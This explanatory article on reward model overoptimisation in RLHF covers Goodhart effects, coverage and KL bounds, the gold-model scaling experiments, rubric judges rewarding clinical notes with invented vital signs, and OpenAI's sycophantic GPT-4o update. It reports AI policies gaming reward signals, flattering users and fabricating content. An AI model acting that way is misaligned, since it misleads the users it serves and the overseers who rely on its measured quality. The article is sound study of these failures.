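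*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with language models. In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The researchers restricted the model to two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could calculate the tilted policy exactly. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. The policy's error rate rose from 3.1% before optimisation to 37.7% at β = 0.25. When the researchers corrected the judge's scores using 256 labelled answers drawn from the base policy, the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct.

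In their other experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues actually trained a policy, and they used a less contrived judge. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. They had a stronger model revise the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes from the base policy, then trained the policy against the revised judge. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. Quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. At the initial rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight notes has only about a 12% chance of including any with at least three invented vital signs.

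A reward model can be very wrong about a rare output because rare outputs have the fewest labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate this with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare output 1 with output 2 a thousand times, but with output 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, output 3 wins that single comparison 27% of the time. If it does, the loss keeps falling as output 3's score rises without limit, and a fully optimised policy ends up giving only output 3.

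In practice, developers stop fitting long before any score becomes infinite. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, an output's score depends on its wins minus its losses, so one lucky win raises it only slightly. Training a neural network on one output also changes its scores for others, which can correct the error from a lucky win or spread it.

### How best-of-n meets the same flaw

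Best-of-n selects a flawed output whenever at least one of the n draws is flawed, because flawed outputs have the highest score. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. In this example, best-of-n and penalised training change only the share of flawed outputs, so best-of-1,000 gives the same policy as penalised training with β at about 0.67.

The size of an error matters less for best-of-n than for exponential tilting. If the flawed output scored 0.01 instead of 5, best-of-1,000 would still choose it 63% of the time, while the tilted policy at β = 0.5 would produce it barely more often than the base policy does. But best-of-n can never make an output more than n times as probable as it was under the base policy, however high its score, while exponential tilting has no such limit.

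The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the ranks of the outputs. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. If there are no ties and every individual output is very improbable, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The highest of n independent draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

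*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound when outputs tie or have appreciable probability. The flawed-output example has many ties, so for n = 1,000 the actual divergence is 3.7 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

### The coverage bound

A reward model's error on the base policy's outputs does put a limit on its error under another policy, as long as the base policy gives every output that the other one does. The mean error under π can be written as an average over the base policy, with each output weighted by how much more probable it has become:

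E_π[e] = E_π₀[w·e], where w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Applied here, it gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(E_π₀[w²]) · √(E_π₀[e²]) = √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀)) · √(E_π₀[e²])

The chi-squared divergence χ²(π ‖ π₀) is the average of w² under the base policy π₀, minus 1, where the weight w = π/π₀ is the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under π₀. It measures how poorly π₀ covers the outputs of π. If π often gives outputs that are rare under π₀, some weights are very large, and squaring them makes the divergence large.

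In the example, the reward model overrates a flawed output by 6. The root-mean-square error under the base policy is √(0.001 × 36), or 0.19. At β = 0.5, the coverage factor is 30.25, so the bound on the mean error is 5.74. The actual mean error is 0.957 × 6, which is also 5.74. The bound is almost exact because the policy moved towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. It would be far too high if the policy had moved towards rare outputs that the reward model scored correctly.

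For best-of-n, the average of w² is at most n²/(2n − 1), so the coverage factor is roughly √(n/2), or about 22 when n = 1,000. In the example, this gives an upper bound of 4.2 on the mean error, and the actual mean error is 3.8.

KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if all errors lie within a range of width M, the mean error can change by at most M·√(KL/2). In the example, M is 6. At β = 1 the bound is 3.0, but the actual change is 0.77. At β = 0.5 the bound is 10.8, which guarantees nothing because the mean error can't change by more than 6.

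### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls below the highest that any policy could earn. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist with the kind of regularisation used in RLHF.

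The two results are compatible because the error must be lower when the data cover some outputs more thinly. Suppose the flawed output has a base probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The root-mean-square error is then only 0.006. The share of flawed outputs is 2.2% at β = 0.5, which a developer might tolerate, but 99.8% at β = 0.25. A developer who sees only the average error can't tell whether it comes from small errors everywhere or from one large error on a rare output.

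Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include the coverage bound in a broader result. They ask how far a policy's measured performance, its average proxy reward minus the KL penalty on a finite sample, can be from what it would be with the true reward, the exact penalty and unlimited data. With high probability, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

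- a sampling error, which shrinks as the developer evaluates more prompts and outputs
- a reward-shift error, which is the coverage factor times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution
- a clipping error, which arises because training code often limits the log ratio log[π(y)/π₀(y)] to a range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme outputs don't destabilise training

More evaluation reduces only the sampling error. Changes in the prompts also contribute to the reward shift, and Tang and colleagues show that the coverage factor is at most the product of a prompt factor and an output factor. If a type of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but 25% of the prompts used in training, and the mix is otherwise the same, the prompt factor is 2.6. Multiplied by an output factor of 30, this allows the reward model's error to grow by a factor of nearly 80.

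Clipping weakens the penalty where it matters most, on the outputs whose probability has risen most. With τ = 5, the penalty counts an output's log ratio as 5 once the output is more than e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as it was under the base policy. In the flawed-output example at β = 0.5, a flawed output is 957 times as probable as before, so its log ratio is 6.86, but the penalty counts it as 5. For this policy, clipping understates the total penalty by 0.89, almost as much as the true reward the policy has lost.

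The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the chi-squared divergence is finite. Applying it also requires knowing the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward, which can't be determined from comparisons. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying where error comes from than for calculating how much error a given training run has.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) derives regret bounds for a small neural network that has to learn which features matter. The inputs are normally distributed, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction. A lower β concentrates the policy on outputs with higher estimated rewards, but it also exponentially amplifies the network's errors. The bounds therefore hold only for a limited range of β, which is narrower when an imperfect proxy determines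 which training examples get the most weight. This shows that the safe strength of optimisation depends on how well the reward model has learned, although the setting is too simple to suggest values of β for a language model.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which divides the law into four effects.

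Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among outputs with proxy reward r̂, the expected true reward is

E[r | r̂] = r̂ · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, an output that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Selecting for high scores partly selects for positive errors, so the selected output's true reward tends to be lower than its score. Outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

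Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds, as with the padded 1,000-word answer in the earlier length example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* classifies a reward model's out-of-distribution failures as extremal Goodhart and suggests that they explain most of the decline in true reward in its experiments.

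The tilting formula gives a condition for when this decline begins. As training gets stronger (as 1/β increases), the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy, which is never negative. The mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward:

d E_π*[r] / d(1/β) = Cov_π*(r, r̂)

If the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, the covariance between its scores and the true reward equals the variance of the true reward. A variance can't be negative, so the average true reward never falls as optimisation continues. Overoptimisation begins when the covariance becomes negative, which means that higher-scoring outputs from the current policy tend to be worse.

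Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers are often longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. The researchers did not think their 2022 models could do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

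Even without extremal effects, the possible improvement is limited. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the proxy is perfect, a policy that moves K nats from the base policy gains at most σ√(2K), which is 4σ at 8 nats. If the proxy contains noise with the same variance as the true reward, the limit at 8 nats falls to 2.8σ.

Aouad and colleagues proved that the amount of preference data imposes a second limit. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons, no method can gain more than

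σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1% and M is 100,000, the data can support about 7.6 nats of movement and a gain of 3.9σ. Collecting ten times as much data raises these limits to 9.9 nats and 4.5σ. Moving further than the data can support doesn't raise the maximum gain, and it exposes the policy to the proxy's errors. The independence assumption is strong, because it means that comparing two responses provides no information about a third. A real reward model generalises between similar outputs, so its limit may be higher.

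### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

How often extreme errors occur also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

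Suppose the base policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of outputs, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has an average score about 15 points higher, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above one million on one output in 100,000, the average gain is still about 15 points, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats.

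With a light tail, the KL penalty cancels this strategy's advantage, because the extreme outputs are so rare under the base policy. If the probability of a score above t is exp(−t), for example, the same two policies each gain about 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero can do no better on the true reward than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an enormous proxy reward with no improvement in the true reward, which could also be worse than before. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the proxy reward would both grow during training.

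They also proved that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence, even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. Almost all the highest-scoring outputs are then ordinary ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that as the score threshold rises, the average true reward of outputs above it tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, but either way the average stops improving.

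To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This suggests that the reward models were light-tailed, but no search can cover all possible sequences, and the result may not apply to newer or larger reward models.

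Reward models with apparently light tails still suffer from overoptimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the models' errors depend on the true reward. The errors depend on it in the flawed-output example, where the only output with an error is also the only bad one. The scores in that example are bounded, so they have no heavy tails. A rubric reward between 0 and 1 also has no heavy tails in the strict sense, but a small enough β can still drive the policy to an output that the verifier wrongly marks as perfect.

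### Why distance alone does not determine harm

The bounds give the largest error that could occur at a given distance from the base policy, but the actual error depends on which direction the policy moves. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, all equally likely under the base policy. The true reward of each is 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1, so the mean error is 0.33. A policy with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the base policy and has a mean error of 0.15. A policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is much closer, at 0.013 nats, but has a larger mean error of 0.40.

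In that example, the true reward never changes. Wahi's larger example has five outputs and compares two faulty proxies:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy's mean true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. As β falls, the mean true reward first rises to about 0.67, because output c gains probability, and then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05 as probability shifts to d and e. With best-of-n, the mean true reward rises to 0.68 as n grows and then falls towards 0.10, the true reward of output e. A developer who stopped early enough would get a much better policy than the base policy.

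Proxy B overrates a, the most common output and the worst, and slightly underrates c, but is accurate on every other output. Optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. A policy that gives only a has a true reward of 0 and a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base policy, while one that gives only c has a true reward of 0.90 and a divergence of 1.83 nats. A KL limit of 1 nat would therefore allow the worst policy and exclude the best one.

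## How does true quality change as optimisation continues?

In most experiments that optimise a policy hard against an imperfect reward model, true quality rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers have fitted formulas that predict this curve well within a given set-up. Quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on which outputs the reward model misjudges.

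### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers, including the overoptimised one described earlier, with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each summariser's output with summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation produced summaries that labelers liked better than before. With stronger optimisation, labelers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became negatively correlated with labelers' actual preferences.

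One heavily optimised policy had moved about 250 nats from the base policy. Overoptimisation had made its summaries worse. They were long, poor and full of quirks, but they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

The reward model did much better on summaries from a normally optimised policy. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeler 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from the base policy of the same size, and 62.3% of the time on pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. But agreement between labelers also dropped, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the trained policy's summaries were probably harder to tell apart.

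Measuring this curve in detail with human judgments is too expensive, because each point requires many labels and fitting a formula requires many points.

### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of human readers by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead, which they called the gold model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

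They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the base policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the base policy's average. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

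The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly overoptimisation eats into it.

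The researchers found these formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them from theory, so the best evidence for them is a prediction made in advance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The formula extrapolated well from low to high KL divergence, but the researchers had already seen the high-KL data when they chose it. It also can't be right close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but this version extrapolated substantially worse.

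The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart (selecting for noise), and most of β to extremal Goodhart (reaching outputs where the proxy no longer tracks true quality). This reading is plausible, but a good fit to the curve doesn't show that the two effects separate so neatly.

### Where quality peaks

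Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the distance at which the gold score is highest. For best-of-n:

R′(d) = α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β

The score at this point is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. The gain returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. The distance there is twice its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

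For reinforcement learning:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

The peak score is β·exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak and about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

As an example, take the invented coefficients α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
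|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.97 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

With these numbers, drawing 1,000 answers instead of 147 takes almost seven times as much compute and gives a slightly worse result (0.76 instead of 0.80). Losing the whole gain would take 24 million draws, which nobody would pay for, but reinforcement learning can reach the bottom row just by running longer.

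### How the reward model's size and data move the peak

Reward models become more accurate with more parameters and more training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

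Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size and measured the effect on the optimised policy, keeping the policy's size and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size. β fell as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, α depended so little on size that one value worked for all the reward models.

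In reinforcement learning, a modest fall in β can move the peak a long way, because the peak's distance depends exponentially on β. In the invented example, lowering β by 20% moves the best-of-n peak from 4 to 6.3 nats and raises its height from 0.80 to 1.00. The same reduction moves the reinforcement learning peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.88. For the same reason, a small error in estimating β causes a large error in predicting when true quality will peak during a training run.

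More data also improved gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the coefficients change with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although the researchers note that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

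They checked whether the small datasets had allowed too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, reduced it to 0.655. Adding new comparisons therefore helped much more than repeating old ones.

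Gao and colleagues also suspected, on evidence they describe as weak, that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their sizes and amounts of data. Researchers later found that reward models from the wrong lineage train worse policies than their benchmark scores suggest, which is a reason to doubt that the claim holds across different kinds of reward model.

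In 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a theoretical limit on how much true quality can improve with a given amount of data, and tested it with their gold model. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which provided up to 300,000 comparisons, and they fitted proxies of three sizes to different amounts of this data. The gain in gold score that the data could support grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held for all three proxy sizes, for noisy labels, and for both best-of-n and exponential tilting. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted significantly worse.

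More data therefore brings only small gains. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 10,000 comparisons would require 10¹⁶ comparisons. However, all the answers came from a single policy. Comparisons of the unusual answers that optimisation produces may do more to prevent overoptimisation than new comparisons of that policy's ordinary answers.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

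In the invented example, 10 nats is well past the peak for best-of-n but well before it for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues' real measurements also showed that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at every step, and each change builds on the last. Without a penalty, the policy's divergence from the base policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas best-of-n's divergence grows only with log n. Some changes, such as a switch to different but equally good phrasing, increase divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score.

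Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score then peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average reward, human judges rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO as similar in quality, although the PPO policy was further from the base policy.

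A KL limit that works for one method therefore can't be used to choose a safe limit for another. Within one method, KL divergence was still a useful measure. For example, the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

### What the gold model leaves out

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how far the gold model can be from human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", the right answer, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a much lower gold score (−0.34). Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model, like the proxy, scored it above the right answer.

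The experiment counts the pothole answer as a success. More generally, it measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model share an error, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score, so quality could decline more steeply than the experiment measures.

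Other limits concern how far the results generalise. All the main experiments used the InstructGPT set-up and mostly default PPO settings, although the researchers saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a system that answers questions using web pages. Both formulas also fall without limit as d increases, so they can't describe any measure of quality that has a minimum. Each run used one fixed reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula implies that retraining that model during the run would raise the final score.

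### Rubric judges and training without a reward model

Rubric rewards can produce the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer against a rubric. They tested the policy every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the test answers. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to use at every training step.

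Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap had widened from 29 to 44 points. The stronger judge's score had fallen by only about 3 points, but in a parallel experiment on science questions it fell by 21.5 points, from 67.5% to about 46%.

Since both judges marked the same answers against the same rubrics, the growing gap suggests verifier failure rather than badly chosen criteria. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in one judge would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a stronger judge could produce this divergence if its own errors changed as the policy changed. They report scores by training step instead of KL divergence, so their curves confirm the pattern but don't test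 Gao and colleagues' formula.

A policy's true quality can also decline without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained this way, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those in the dataset. The formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The decline therefore seems to come from learning from limited comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

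### When quality does not rise and then fall

Some reward model errors are harmless. In the simplest case, which Wahi gives, the reward model overrates every output by the same amount, so best-of-n still picks the same outputs.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out what decides the shape of the curve. Let u again be an output's rank by proxy score among the base policy's outputs, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the true reward at that rank. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

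R(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top of the ranking, so the effect on average true reward depends on how true reward varies along the ranking. In one example, the true reward r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the very top. If the highest true reward is 1, the average is 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 for best-of-12, and falls to 0.27 for best-of-100 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

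Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes:

- Steady improvement, when outputs with higher proxy scores are better all the way up.
- Reward hacking, the familiar rise and fall.
- Immediate decline, as when the reward model's favourite is the base policy's most common output and also its worst.
- "Reward grokking", in which quality first falls and later recovers, because the proxy misranks ordinary outputs but gets the very best ones right.

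They state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several similar methods, any bounded true reward gives one of these four shapes, with at most one turning point. This is too general. Suppose an output is good (reward 1) if it ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad (reward 0) otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output with probability

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 40% for n = 1, 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 45 and 63% for n = 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. However, the four shapes cover every case where the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking.

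Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to choose n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and finds the point where the curve stops rising. If the curve has two turning points, HedgeTune could settle on the low one. A developer has to buy the true scores from people or from a stronger judge, but only once for each policy and reward model.

To see which shapes occur with trained reward models, they fitted 44-million-parameter proxies to between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with either no label noise or 25% noise. For each of 800 prompts, they then applied best-of-n to a pool of 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In many runs, the true reward rose and then fell, and this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In others, the true reward fell from the start. In some runs with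 noisy labels, it fell or stayed flat at low and moderate n, then rose suddenly.

The late rises are the least certain of these results, because at large n the average depends on only a few top-ranked answers per prompt, and the researchers don't explain why the rises occur. The immediate declines are harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, which always gives an initial gain if α is positive. A small reward model alone doesn't explain the declines, since Gao and colleagues used proxies with as few as 3 million parameters. Label noise may be part of the reason, because their gold labels had none. Developers can't assume that a little optimisation is safe, so they need to check the first steps as well as the later ones.

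### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure in ChatGPT resembles these experiments in some ways. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

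The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

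Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because the users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The case fits the general pattern because measures of approval looked good while the quality OpenAI wanted had declined. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training, so it was a poor test for bias in that signal. A gold model that shares its proxy's errors is a poor test for those errors for the same reason.

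It isn't a clear case of overoptimisation, however. OpenAI changed the mix of rewards, whereas in the experiments the reward stayed fixed and only the amount of optimisation increased. OpenAI hasn't published measurements of quality at different stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether an earlier version trained on the same rewards would have been better. The ratings may also have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment. If so, the fault lay in what OpenAI chose to reward, and a more capable reward model trained to predict the same ratings would have had the same bias.

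## Why might a more capable policy find more errors in a weaker reward model?

A more capable policy can produce a wider range of outputs than a weaker one, including more convincing mistakes. It can also earn reward by doing the task better, without exploiting the reward model's errors. Greater capability could therefore increase or reduce exploitation, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

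### How capacity gaps arise

Developers most often use a small reward model to save compute, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. A larger reward model would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed, because PPO also uses a value model, which started as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI's researchers thought a larger reward model might predict preferences better, but in preliminary experiments the small ones led to equally strong policies.

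A gap can also open during training, because the policy keeps changing after the reward model is frozen. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated updates to a chat model in production, with new preference data at each round. On the newest batch from its own training period, one reward model was 74.2% accurate on "static" conversations and 66.9% on "interactive" ones. On batches collected after their training data ended, reward models were only about 55–60% and 50–55% accurate, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Prompts and labelers' tastes may also have changed, so changes in the policy probably don't explain the whole drop.

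A third source of the policy's advantage is computation per answer. If a policy writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, and a reward model of the same size reads only the answer, the policy processes 21 times as many tokens, excluding the prompt. Showing the reasoning to the reward model would even out the token counts, but the reward model would still be limited in what it could check in one pass.

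In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers tried to limit the gap between the chat model and its reward models. They started the reward models from checkpoints of the chat models and changed only the final layer, so that both would have the same knowledge. They also kept collecting comparisons between outputs of the latest chat model, over a million in total, and retrained the reward models as new batches arrived. This retraining narrows the gap that develops as the chat model is trained, but neither method lets a reward model do more computation before it scores an answer.

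### More exploits within reach

Wahi proves a simple result about sets of policies. Let g(π) be the proxy's mean error under a policy π, positive when the proxy overrates the policy. If every policy in a set A also belongs to a larger set B, then

sup_(π∈A) g(π) ≤ sup_(π∈B) g(π)

where sup means the least upper bound, in effect the worst case. The proof takes one line, since any policy that achieves a given overestimate in A is also available in B. If a large model can imitate everything a small one does, its worst exploit is at least as bad.

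By the same reasoning, however, the best policy in B earns at least as much true reward as the best policy in A, so the result doesn't predict whether a larger model will end up better or worse after training. Wahi adds that researchers have to establish the inclusion for each pair of models, and that a search through the larger set may miss an exploit that a more structured search of the smaller set finds quickly. A KL penalty also ties each model to its own base policy, so the policies that the large model can reach with a small penalty may not include those that the small model can.

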